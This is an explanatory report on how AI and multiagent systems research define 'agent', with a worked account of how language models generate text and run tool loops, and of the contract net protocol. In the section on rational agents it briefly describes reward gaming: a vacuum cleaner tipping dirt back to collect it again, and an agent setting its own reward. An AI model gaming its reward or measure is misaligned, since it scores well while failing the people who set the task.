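# What "agent" means in artificial intelligence and multiagent systems research, and whether it describes a language model

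## What do "agent" and "language model" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and people use it to generate text. Many companies now sell products built on language models as "agents". Whether the word fits depends on how those products work and on what "agent" means, which researchers disagreed about long before the products existed.

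The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked at the Thirteenth International Workshop on Distributed AI that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents, just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) reported the remark in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field. They argued that differences over terminology hardly matter if many people are building useful software. But they worried that without some discussion, "agent" might become a "noise" term that anyone could misuse and that would confuse researchers themselves.

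Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, saw no chance of a consensus definition. He pointed out that AI researchers do not own the word as they own "fuzzy logic", because travel agents and estate agents use it too. Even software researchers used it for very different kinds of work, and he cited one author who counted print monitors and fax redial as simple agents. Some of his colleagues had coined replacements such as "knowbot", "softbot" and "taskbot", but he doubted that these solved anything. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, still found "no real agreement" on what an agent is.

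In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions of "agent" then in use and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. This may partly explain why the definitions differ, since someone who builds robots will notice different things from someone who builds email filters.

### One who acts, and one who acts for another

Franklin and Graesser found two common uses of the word underlying these definitions. An agent may be one who acts, or can act, or it may be one who acts in place of another with permission. A hunting fox is an agent only in the first sense, while an estate agent selling a house is an agent in both, because they act for a client within the limits the client permits.

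A representative acts in place of someone else, so every representative is also an agent in the plainer sense of something that acts, but many things that act represent nobody. Franklin and Graesser therefore set out to define "agent" in the plainer sense and left representation as a possible addition. The same order makes sense for a language model, because a system that does not act cannot act on a customer's behalf.

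The inference holds only if "act" keeps one meaning, and in practice the meaning can shift. A courier who delivers a sealed letter acts for the sender but decides almost nothing. So calling software an agent because it does errands for a user leaves open how much it decides for itself. Definitions from the 1990s often combined acting for someone with deciding for oneself. An IBM white paper that Franklin and Graesser quote described intelligent agents as software that works on behalf of a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy". In Nwana's own definition, which he offered reluctantly, an agent likewise accomplishes tasks on behalf of its user. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), by contrast, required a system to sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment and so realise the goals its designers built it for, but she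 did not require it to act for a user.

Nwana recalls that some subscribers to a mailing list on software agents wanted to add a financial or legal element to the definition of "agent", and that others derided the idea. From here on, "agent" on its own has its broadest AI meaning, which is anything that can be viewed as sensing an environment and acting on it. Uses of "agent" to mean a representative are identified as such.

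### How two research communities came to share the word

Histories differ on where the idea of an agent began. Some trace it to John McCarthy in the mid-1950s and to Oliver Selfridge, who coined the term a few years later for a program that could take a goal, work out the necessary computer operations and ask a person for advice when it got stuck. Nwana starts with Hewitt's actor model of the 1970s, which is easier to connect to later multiagent research.

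*A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) describes an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". In this general model of computation, actors only send messages to other actors. Numbers, lists, functions and whole databases all count as actors, so "agent" here does not imply initiative or intelligence. The paper also offers students a social picture of the model, a cooperating society of "little men" who can each address their acquaintances and politely ask for a task to be done. Later researchers working on multiple agents kept this social picture but expected much more of each agent.

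In June 1980, 22 people met near Boston for the first workshop on distributed AI, the study of problems that seem unsuited to a single problem solver. They had a wide range of views on what the topic was, and one purpose of the meeting was to reach an informal consensus on the term (Davis, 1980, *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*). Davis and Reid Smith presented a scheme called the contract net, which illustrates the kind of work discussed. A computer with a problem too big for it splits the problem up, keeps one piece and broadcasts an announcement of the others. Idle computers compare the announcements they receive and bid for tasks that suit them. The first computer picks a bidder for each task, and the winner may split its own task in the same way.

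All of this assumed goodwill among the participants in a system, whom Davis described as perfectly willing to accommodate one another, with a single task and no other roles. Other researchers dropped that assumption. Jennings and colleagues describe how the field divided into two camps, distributed problem solving and multi-agent systems. In distributed problem solving, designers build every interaction strategy into the system from the start. A multi-agent system may bring together autonomous agents that already exist, under no global control. The name "multi-agent systems" later spread to the whole field.

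Mainstream AI came to agents separately, and late. Wooldridge and Jennings found it surprising that AI researchers had given little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s, since AI can be defined as the attempt to build them. Jennings and colleagues attribute the delay to researchers studying learning, reasoning, vision and so on separately, and expecting the pieces to be easy to combine. When planning programs that did well in toy worlds failed to scale up to realistic ones, researchers turned to whole systems that have to respond to their surroundings in time. By 1995, according to Franklin and Graesser, 200 colleges and universities were using a new textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that defined an agent in the broad sense used here.

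In the same decade, the market research firm Ovum predicted that sales of agent software in the United States and Europe would grow from an estimated $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion by 2000. Nwana thought this forecast was perhaps too optimistic, and he sympathised with cynics who said that everybody was now calling everything an agent. By 1998 some observers feared a backlash like the one AI had suffered in the 1980s.

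In 2002 three meetings combined in Bologna to form the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). AAMAS's *Past Events* lists them as the sixth conference on autonomous agents, the fifth on multiagent systems and the ninth workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. In Endriss, Nowé and colleagues (2021), published in *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, Maria Gini remembers the autonomous agents researchers as builders of complete systems and the distributed AI researchers as more concerned with theory. Michael Luck, another contributor, recalls that many researchers at the time avoided the labels "artificial intelligence" and "agents" when describing their work. Companies now use both labels to market their products.

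After the merger, the two communities shared a conference but still had no common definition of an agent. Researchers who study a single machine in its surroundings can use a very broad definition, while those who study machines that must reach agreements with one another usually require more. The best-known list of requirements, from Wooldridge and Jennings, consists of autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness.

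### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters: a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. The input to the network is a sequence of tokens called the context, up to some maximum length. For every token in the vocabulary, the network computes the probability that this token comes next. If x_t stands for the token at position t, the output is the distribution

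p(x_t | x_1 ... x_(t-1)),

that is, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x_1 ... x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × ... × p(x_n | x_1 ... x_(n-1)).

The network outputs only the distribution. An ordinary program then selects one token from it, usually by a weighted random draw, appends the token to the context and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the program selects a special token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. A 500-token reply takes about 500 runs of the network.

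The program can also make the draw more or less random through a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same question can give different answers even though the network hasn't changed.

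The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them. Developers set the weights by training. In the first and longest stage they run the network over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its distribution with the token that actually follows. The penalty at position t is

−log p(x_t | x_1 ... x_(t-1)),

with the natural logarithm. A network that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. An algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the average penalty. To predict text well the network has to pick up grammar, a great many facts and the usual course of arguments and conversations, though the training target never mentions any of these.

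A network that has only been through this stage continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies. They also collect feedback, often by asking people which of two replies they prefer, train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the second network. Developers also give the model tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass its tests, and make the token sequences that led to success more probable.

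Later training changes what the probabilities mean. After the first stage, p(x_t | x_1 ... x_(t-1)) is an estimate of how existing text would continue. Training on feedback and tasks then shifts the probabilities towards outputs that win approval or solve the problem, and it may score a whole reply or a long series of steps instead of each token separately. The model still generates text in the same way. In ordinary use its weights also stay fixed, so information from one run can carry over to the next only through the context.

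### Single completion, chat use and the tool loop

The same network can be set up in quite different ways, three of which recur throughout the comparison with agents. Suppose a person's short computer program keeps crashing.

In a *single completion*, the model receives text and generates text, and does nothing else. The person pastes in the program and the model generates a corrected version, which has no further effect unless someone uses it.

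*Chat use* consists of repeated completions in which a person reads each reply and writes the next message. Our programmer tries the correction, sees a new error and reports it. The software then gives the network the whole conversation so far, or as much of it as fits, as a new context. The network appears to remember the earlier exchange because this context includes the transcript. Between messages, the person does all the work in the outside world: running the code, judging the result and deciding whether to go on.

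In a *tool loop*, a program carries out actions the model requests and feeds the results back until the task ends. The model produces only tokens, but some of them form a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a command and the file to run it on. The program executes the command, appends the output to the context and runs the network again. One pass might open the file, the next might change a line and a third might run the tests, and nobody needs to read these intermediate steps. The loop ends when the model produces an answer that contains no request, when the program reaches a limit on time or cost, or when a person stops it.

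Real products mix these arrangements. A chat service that searches the web before it replies has a short tool loop inside each turn, and some tool loops pause for a person's approval before they delete a file or spend money.

The phrase "the model" causes a lot of confusion because it can mean either the trained network, which turns a context into a distribution over tokens, or the whole product. The product includes the network, the program that draws the tokens, instructions the developer has placed in the context, stored notes from earlier conversations, filters, tools, and the passwords and permissions that let those tools reach other computers. "The model sent an email" is true of some products but not of any network alone, because other software has to send the email. This report uses "language model" to mean the network and names the other parts of the product where they matter.

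Franklin and Graesser observed that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in an environment without light, and they concluded that whether a system is an agent depends on its environment. On that view, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether "the model" is an agent, if one means the network and the other means a product that can edit files.

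## How does artificial intelligence define an agent?

The fourth and latest edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021), a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. An actuator is whatever the agent acts with, such as a person's hands or a robot's motors. The first edition (1995) gave the same definition but used "effectors" instead of "actuators".

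Software can easily meet this definition. A program can take in keystrokes, file contents and network packets as percepts, and it can act by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. The environment could in principle be the whole universe, but in practice Russell and Norvig mean the part that affects what the agent perceives and that the agent's actions affect. In the first edition, they argued that whether an environment is real or artificial, like a keyboard and screen, matters less than how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, its percepts and its goals. One of their examples was an interactive English tutor, whose percepts are typed words and whose actions are printing exercises and corrections.

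The definition doesn't require an agent to be intelligent or to do its job well. A robot that keeps driving into walls is still an agent.

### The agent function and the agent program

An agent's percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far. The agent function maps every possible percept sequence to an action:

f: P* → A,

where P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of them, and A is the set of actions. If the agent chooses partly at random, an observer would have to try each sequence many times to find the probability of each action. The agent program is the code that runs on some physical machine and produces this behaviour. Russell and Norvig insist on keeping the two apart, because the function describes the agent from outside and the program is what someone actually has to build.

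They illustrate the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. Under one simple agent function, it sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A programmer could implement this as a table with a row for every percept sequence, but the table for ten steps would have 1,398,100 rows. A program of a few lines that uses only the current percept implements the same agent function.

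For harder tasks, the table would be too large to build. Russell and Norvig calculate that a table for chess would need at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10^80 atoms. They see the central challenge for AI as finding small programs that behave as well as the table would. Since different programs can produce the same behavior, someone who knows only the agent function can't tell whether the program reasons, follows a few rules or looks up its answers.

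### Rational agents

Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure, which scores the sequence of environment states that the agent's actions cause. A rational agent selects, for each possible percept sequence, an available action that it can expect to maximise this score, given those percepts and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns one point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean. The simple program is then rational, since no other program has a higher expected score. But if the vacuum cleaner also loses a point for each movement, the same program is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

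Designers can easily choose the wrong performance measure. If they reward the amount of dirt collected, a rational vacuum cleaner can tip the dirt back onto the floor and collect it again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to reward the result they want in the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they think will produce it.

Rationality concerns expected results, so a rational agent can still fail. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a door that falls off an airliner overhead. His decision to cross was rational because he could not have known the door would fall.

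Russell and Norvig hold that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, and that the performance measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or user. Some programs contain an explicit version of the measure, and others do not. Showing that a machine is rational by some measure therefore does not show that the machine represents that measure, let alone that it wants anything.

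### The formal model, with a thermostat

Michael Wooldridge (1999), in *Intelligent Agents*, wrote down both sides of the interaction. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. The agent is a function

action: S* → A,

which takes the sequence of states so far and returns an action. The environment is a function

env: S × A → ℘(S),

where ℘(S) is the set of all subsets of S. Given the current state and an action, env returns the set of states that might come next. If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic.

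Together the two functions generate histories of the form

s_0 –a_0→ s_1 –a_1→ s_2 –a_2→ ...

A history is possible if it meets two conditions. Each action must be the one the agent's function gives for the states so far, so that a_u = action((s_0, ..., s_u)). Each new state must be one the environment allows after the previous state and action, so that s_u is a member of env(s_(u-1), a_(u-1)). The agent's behaviour in an environment is the set of all possible histories, which makes some safety claims precise. For example, a nuclear reactor controller is safe in this sense if the reactor blows up in none of these histories.

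Wooldridge's simplest example is a thermostat, which he admits is overused. The room is either cold or warm enough ("ok"), and the heating is either on or off. The thermostat's rule is

action(cold) = on, action(ok) = off.

It consults only the present state and ignores the past, so Wooldridge calls it purely reactive. He adds that switching the heating on may achieve nothing if the door is open. One way to fill in the environment is

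env(cold, on) = {cold, ok}
env(cold, off) = {cold}
env(ok, on) = {ok}
env(ok, off) = {cold, ok}.

One possible history is then

cold –on→ cold –on→ ok –off→ ok –off→ cold –on→ ...

In the first step, the heating is on but the room stays cold, perhaps because a door is open. No possible history contains "cold –off→", because the thermostat never leaves the heating off in a cold room.

So far the thermostat has had direct access to the state of the room. Wooldridge then adds a function see: S → P, which maps states to percepts, and redefines action as a function from percept sequences to actions, P* → A. This is Russell and Norvig's agent function. To illustrate the change, he describes the world by two facts, whether the temperature is right and whether John Major is Prime Minister. This gives four states but only two percepts, because the thermostat can't detect who is Prime Minister. It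 couldn't detect an open door either, even though that would affect the heating.

Wooldridge also considers agents with memory, which update an internal state after each percept and use that state to choose an action. He points out that a function from whole sequences to actions could already do anything these agents can do. Memory does make an agent easier to build.

### Choosing by expected utility

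Wooldridge's env lists what might happen without saying how likely it is. Russell and Norvig call a model of that sort nondeterministic, and they reserve "stochastic" for a model with explicit probabilities. An agent that weighs risks needs the probabilities. It also needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. It then picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

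EU(a) = sum over outcomes s of P(s | a) × U(s).

Take an invented case. The room is cold, and the heating will warm it with probability 0.9 if the window is shut and 0.2 if the window is open. The controller can't see the window but puts the probability that it is shut at 0.7. A warm room is worth 10 and running the heating costs 3. The chance that heating works is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

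so switching on is worth 0.69 × 10 − 3 = 3.9. Leaving the heating off is worth 0. The controller switches it on, just as the thermostat would.

The controller and the thermostat behave differently when conditions change. If the window is known to be open, switching on is worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so the controller leaves the heating off. If the price of heating rises from 3 to 8, switching on is worth −1.1 even when the state of the window is unknown, so the controller again leaves the heating off. The thermostat turns the heating on in both cases, and somebody would have to replace its rule to stop it.

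The controller can also calculate whether to look at the window first. If it looks, it has a 0.7 probability of finding the window shut and gaining 6, and otherwise finds it open and gains 0, for an average gain of 4.2. Looking is therefore worth up to 0.3. Russell and Norvig call such actions information gathering and count them as part of rationality, so a rational agent looks before it crosses a busy road.

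The controller's behaviour is not enough to show that it has a goal while the thermostat has only a rule. An engineer could work out the best action for every combination of window and price in advance and store the answers as a longer list of rules. That device would have the same agent function as the controller over those cases without calculating anything. Russell and Norvig accept this consequence. They hold that any rational agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and they describe their rule-following vacuum cleaner as rational although it has no explicit utility function. An explicit utility function makes an agent more flexible, since a designer can change one number and leave the rest of the program alone.

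### The reinforcement learning agent

In these examples a person supplied the rule or the probabilities. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that find out how to behave from rewards, and its standard textbook is Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step t the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. It tries to maximise the total reward over time, which in the usual notation is

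G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + ...

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent's policy is how it chooses actions, often written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The other main elements in *Reinforcement Learning* are the reward signal, a value function that estimates the long-run reward that follows from a state, and, optionally, a model of the environment that the agent can use for planning. The value function matters because an action with a low immediate reward may lead to states that bring more reward later.

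A learning thermostat would not need any information about windows. Suppose that on each cold evening it receives a reward of 10 if the room gets warm, minus 3 if it ran the heating. After it has tried both actions on enough evenings, its average reward will settle near 3.9 for switching the heating on and will be 0 for leaving it off, so it will come to switch the heating on. With a window sensor, it would learn to leave the heating off when the window is open. In both cases, it has to try the worse action sometimes to learn that it is worse.

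Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also gives a rule for separating the agent from its environment, which is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. The environment can therefore include things the agent fully understands. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find the task hard, just as a person may understand a Rubik's cube and be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of the reward as external, even if the agent knows how it works, because the reward defines the task. An agent that could set its own reward could score highly without doing anything useful. Russell and Norvig likewise put the performance standard for a learning agent outside the agent, so that the agent cannot adjust the standard to suit its behaviour.

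The two textbooks place the boundary between agent and environment differently. Russell and Norvig define an agent as an architecture plus a program, and the architecture includes the physical sensors and actuators. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, a motor that may jam seems to belong to the environment, because the agent can send the motor a signal but can't ensure that it turns. Both choices are reasonable, since an engineer buying motors will want to count them as part of the agent, while someone writing a learning algorithm has good reason to leave them out.

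### Autonomy as learning from experience

For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a machine is autonomous if it runs without anyone operating it. In a footnote to the first edition, they acknowledged that "autonomous" had also come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", and said they were using it in a stronger sense.

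They illustrate a lack of autonomy with the sphex wasp. The female drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an experimenter moves it a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. She lacks autonomy in this sense because she can't learn that her inborn plan is failing, even though no one else controls her.

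A household thermostat similarly runs unattended for years, but it follows a rule that its designer fixed and that experience won't change. Conversely, a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections but asks permission before deleting anything has a good deal of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense but little in the everyday sense.

Russell and Norvig require autonomy only of rational agents, and they don't expect it from the start. An agent with no built-in knowledge would have to act at random until it had learned something. They compare the knowledge a designer builds in to the reflexes that keep an animal alive long enough to learn.

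### Is every program an agent?

Franklin and Graesser objected in 1996 that the textbook definition depends heavily on what counts as an environment, as sensing and as acting. If a program's environment is whatever provides its input and receives its output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, and the word doesn't distinguish agents from programs in general.

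They proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. They allow the agenda to consist of goals that a designer built in. They also specify that nobody else should have to feed the agent its input or interpret and use its output.

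Their test case is a payroll program, which they do not count as an agent. One could say that it senses the world by taking in hours worked and acts on it by issuing payments. But its output does not normally affect what it senses later, because next month's hours will be the same whatever it printed this month. It also runs once and then, as they put it, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They exclude an ordinary spell checker for the same reasons, but they think one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might well be an agent.

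Franklin and Graesser require that an agent's actions affect its later percepts, which the formal model does not. Wooldridge's functions allow an environment in which the agent's next percept is the same whatever it does, and the payroll program's environment is close to that. A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's requirement because the heating changes the temperature that the thermostat then measures, and they accept that it is an agent, along with bacteria. They concede that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes" and that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful until someone adds further requirements.

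A program can also easily become an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. While discussing another definition, they ask what would follow if a payroll program called itself on a certain day of the month. If a company put the program on a timer and had it check the bank balance before paying anyone, nobody would have to start it, and the wages it paid one month would lower the balance it read the next. It would arguably meet all of Franklin and Graesser's conditions, although it would calculate wages exactly as before. Whether a program meets their definition therefore depends more on how it is connected to the world than on the program itself, which will matter for language models.

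Russell and Norvig had answered this kind of objection before it was made. The first edition already described the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser quoted the passage but still offered their own definition. The first edition's example was a clock, a degenerate agent that perceives nothing and moves its hands. The fourth edition uses a pocket calculator, which one could view as choosing to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig allow this description but think it would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They write that AI concerns the other end of the spectrum, where systems have significant computing resources and face nontrivial decisions.

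This is a good defence of the definition as a tool for designers. Someone building a self-driving taxi gains a lot by listing its sensors, actuators, surroundings and what would count as a good journey, even if the same scheme also fits a calculator. As an answer to Franklin and Graesser, however, the defence concedes their point. If anything can be viewed as an agent, we learn almost nothing about a product when someone calls it an agent in this sense. Whether the description is useful depends on what the person using it wants to know.

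Russell and Norvig give a firmer test when they discuss environments that contain several agents. They ask whether an automated taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent or as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like a wave on a beach. They answer that the other vehicle counts as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. This test can rule things out. It leaves open what makes one description better than another, but two people could at least compare how well each description predicts the vehicle's movements.

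In *Agents*, a section of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth instead count anything that acts as an agent, including the wind, gravity and a lamp. They then separate purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world and act to bring them about, from the rest, which they call nature. They treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption, so even a dog may be modelled as purposive in one application and not in another. Their term "purposive agent" is closer to what most people expect "agent" to mean.

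Russell and Norvig don't always use the broad sense either. In their opening chapter they say that all computer programs do something, but that people expect computer agents to do more: operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a prolonged period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A thermostat is an agent by the definition in their second chapter, but it doesn't meet all of these expectations, because it perceives and persists but doesn't adapt or create goals. A company can call its software an agent under that definition, which is very easy to satisfy, while its customers may well expect the abilities listed in the first chapter.

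## What more does multiagent systems research require?

Multiagent systems researchers study programs that have to deal with one another, often on behalf of owners who want different things. A definition that admits anything with sensors and actuators doesn't help them much, so they usually require more. Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak use of the word "agent", which they considered relatively uncontentious, from a stronger use that they expected to cause more argument.

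### The weak notion of agency

In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Wooldridge and Jennings imagine a personal assistant program of this kind. While its owner edits a file, an email arrives from a conference that has accepted one of his papers. The program alerts him to the message and, without prompting, starts looking into travel arrangements. In another scenario, the program obtains a technical report for its owner after an electronic discussion with other people's assistants.

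*Autonomy* means that the program operates without people or other programs directly intervening, and has some control over its actions and internal state. For example, the owner doesn't tell the assistant which database to consult next.

*Reactivity* means that an agent perceives its environment and responds to changes there in a timely way. The environment can be the physical world, a user at a screen, other agents, the internet or all of these together.

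An agent has *pro-activeness* if it also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as the assistant does when it looks for flights. Wooldridge, writing alone in 1999, pointed out that goal-directed behaviour is easy to get in one sense. Every ordinary procedure has a goal, which is the effect its programmer intended, and will achieve it if certain assumptions hold when it starts. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, works well this way. But the procedure relies on conditions staying the same while it runs, and on someone still wanting the result when it finishes. If another program deletes a file halfway through, the procedure may crash.

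The hard part is combining pro-activeness with reactivity. A program that always sticks to its plan will continue after the plan has become hopeless, and one that responds to every event will never finish anything. Wooldridge compared them to managers who stay with a doomed project and managers who keep switching projects. He considered the problem essentially unsolved.

At first, *social ability* for Wooldridge and Jennings required only that agents interact with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of agent communication language. By 1999 Wooldridge wanted more than an exchange of data, which millions of computers do every day. An agent may need help from others who do not share its goals, so it may have to work out what they want, negotiate, and do things it would not otherwise choose to do, such as pay them.

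Even the weak notion has unclear boundaries. Wooldridge and Jennings say that researchers in agent-based software engineering use it too, and quote two of them, Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel, as saying agents "can be as simple as subroutines". A subroutine is a piece of code that runs when other code calls it. It takes no initiative, so it is hard to see how it could be pro-active.

### Agents and intelligent agents

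Wooldridge's basic definition of 1999 requires less than the weak notion. It defines an agent as a computer system in some environment that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. The thermostat and xbiff both meet this definition, though neither negotiates with anyone. Xbiff is a background program that monitors a user's incoming mail and changes an icon on the screen when there is something unread.

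Wooldridge requires the other three properties (being reactive, pro-active and social) only of what he calls an *intelligent* agent. The same list therefore defines an agent in 1995 and an intelligent agent in 1999, so when the multiagent literature calls a program "an agent", readers need to check which one the writer meant.

He explains that researchers agree that autonomy is central but agree on little else, partly because applications differ in what they need. For example, learning from experience is vital in some and undesirable in others. Alonso's *Actions and Agents* (2014) nevertheless makes adaptation one of three principles of agent behaviour, along with autonomy and social behaviour, because designers cannot foresee every situation an agent will meet on the internet. Russell and Norvig would count that adaptation as part of autonomy.

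### The strong notion of agency

Researchers who use "agent" in the strong sense require the four properties and also require that people describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, usually knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers have even worked on emotional agents. Others give an agent a cartoon face, which matters mostly to user interface designers.

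Wooldridge and Jennings sort the mental terms into two groups. Information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, concern what the agent takes to be true of the world. Pro-attitudes, such as desire, intention, obligation and commitment, guide its actions. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest that a description of an agent needs at least one of each. This seems right, since a system needs desires to have a reason to act and beliefs to tell which action would help.

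The strong notion covers two different cases, because Wooldridge and Jennings allow a system to be "either conceptualised or implemented" in mental terms. A programmer may write a program that consults a list labelled "beliefs" before each action, which anyone with the code can check. Or the code may contain nothing like this, and an observer may still find it convenient to predict the program's behaviour by talking about beliefs, though inspecting the code can't confirm that convenience in the same way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this second strategy the intentional stance.

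### Agents and software objects

When programmers first heard about agents, they often saw nothing new in them, because they already wrote software as a collection of objects. An object bundles data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. A bank account object might hold a balance and have methods for deposits and withdrawals. If the programmer makes the balance private, no other part of the program can change it directly.

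Wooldridge accepts that such an object has autonomy over its state, but not over its behaviour, because any other object can run its public methods at any time. When one agent asks another to do something, the agent receiving the request decides whether to do it.

This matters when different organisations build the parts of a system, because an action that suits the program requesting it may be against the interests of the program that would have to carry it out. It makes little difference when one team designs the whole system, since we can assume that all the objects serve a common purpose.

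This contrast is easy to overstate, because ordinary programs can also refuse requests. Alonso illustrates it with a web server, which he says must send a page whenever another computer requests it, but real web servers often refuse, for instance when a visitor has not logged in. A bank account object can likewise reject a withdrawal that exceeds the balance. Wooldridge anticipates this objection. He agrees that a programmer can write a decision into a method and so give an object a stronger kind of autonomy, but replies that the basic object model does not require it. The difference therefore depends on how a program is designed, not on its programming language, and a few extra lines of code can be enough to remove it. Wooldridge also has in mind a particular sort of refusal, in which the program declines because the action does not serve its own objectives.

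Agents and objects also differ in their threads of control. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a computer works through. The standard object model has one thread for the whole system, so when one object calls another's method, the caller waits until the method has finished. Each agent has at least one thread of its own and can keep working while a request is pending. Some programming languages offer "active objects", which also have their own threads and can do things without another object acting on them. Wooldridge describes these as essentially agents that may lack flexible behaviour. A separate thread is not enough for the weak notion of agency, since xbiff also runs on its own.

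### Refusal in the Contract Net protocol

Davis and Reid Smith presented the contract net at the 1980 workshop on distributed AI. It shows what programs need to request work instead of commanding it. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the messages in detail. A computer, or node, with a task to hand out is the manager for that task, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. A node can have both roles at once, for different tasks.

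Suppose a manager needs a crate delivered across town and will pay up to 50. Three carriers, A, B and C, might do it. This example adds prices, which Smith's protocol doesn't have.

The manager begins with a task announcement, which has four main parts:

- an eligibility specification, here that the carrier must have a van in the city
- a short description of the task, including the limit of 50
- a bid specification, which lists what a bid should contain, here a price
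- an expiration time, after which the manager may stop waiting for bids.

Each carrier then assesses the announcement using information that the manager lacks. The job would cost A 40, so A bids 45. It would cost B 55, which is more than the price limit, so B does not bid. C is making another delivery. Smith's protocol lets a manager ask for an immediate answer from nodes that would otherwise stay silent, and C answers BUSY. The other two possible answers are INELIGIBLE and LOW RANKING, and B could have sent LOW RANKING if the manager had asked.

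The manager ranks the bids it has received. It does not have to wait for the deadline if a bid is already satisfactory, so it sends A an award message. A makes the delivery and returns a final report. A has gained 5, and the manager has paid 5 less than its limit.

If the manager had treated B as an object and called its delivery method at a price of 50, the method would have run, and B would have lost 5. The delivery would also have used 55 worth of resources instead of 40. To avoid this, the manager would need every carrier's costs and current workload before making the call. With bids, carriers don't have to share that information.

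Replies from carriers that don't bid are also useful to the manager. If every carrier is busy, Smith suggests that the manager wait and announce the task again. If every carrier is ineligible, it can relax the requirements. In the version with prices, the manager might offer more than 50 if it receives LOW RANKING replies.

Smith restricted refusal more than the slogan about money suggests. A node can decline to bid, but once it bids, it cannot reject an ordinary award. If it wins two contracts, it queues them. An earlier system had allowed nodes to refuse awards, but Smith calculated that this would require at least one extra message per transaction. A node can explicitly refuse a contract only when a manager skips the announcement and sends the task directly to it. The node can then reply that it can't execute the contract and give the reason.

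Smith's nodes also had nothing to gain at one another's expense. He tested the protocol in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles over a wide area. The managers looked for sensors of different types that were well spread out, while the sensor nodes preferred the nearest manager because communication with it would be most reliable. Their criteria differed, but they were all building the same map. B's refusal to make a loss belongs to the later kind of system, in which the participants have separate owners. Smith's protocol works for both kinds of system because each node evaluates tasks by whatever rule its programmer supplies.

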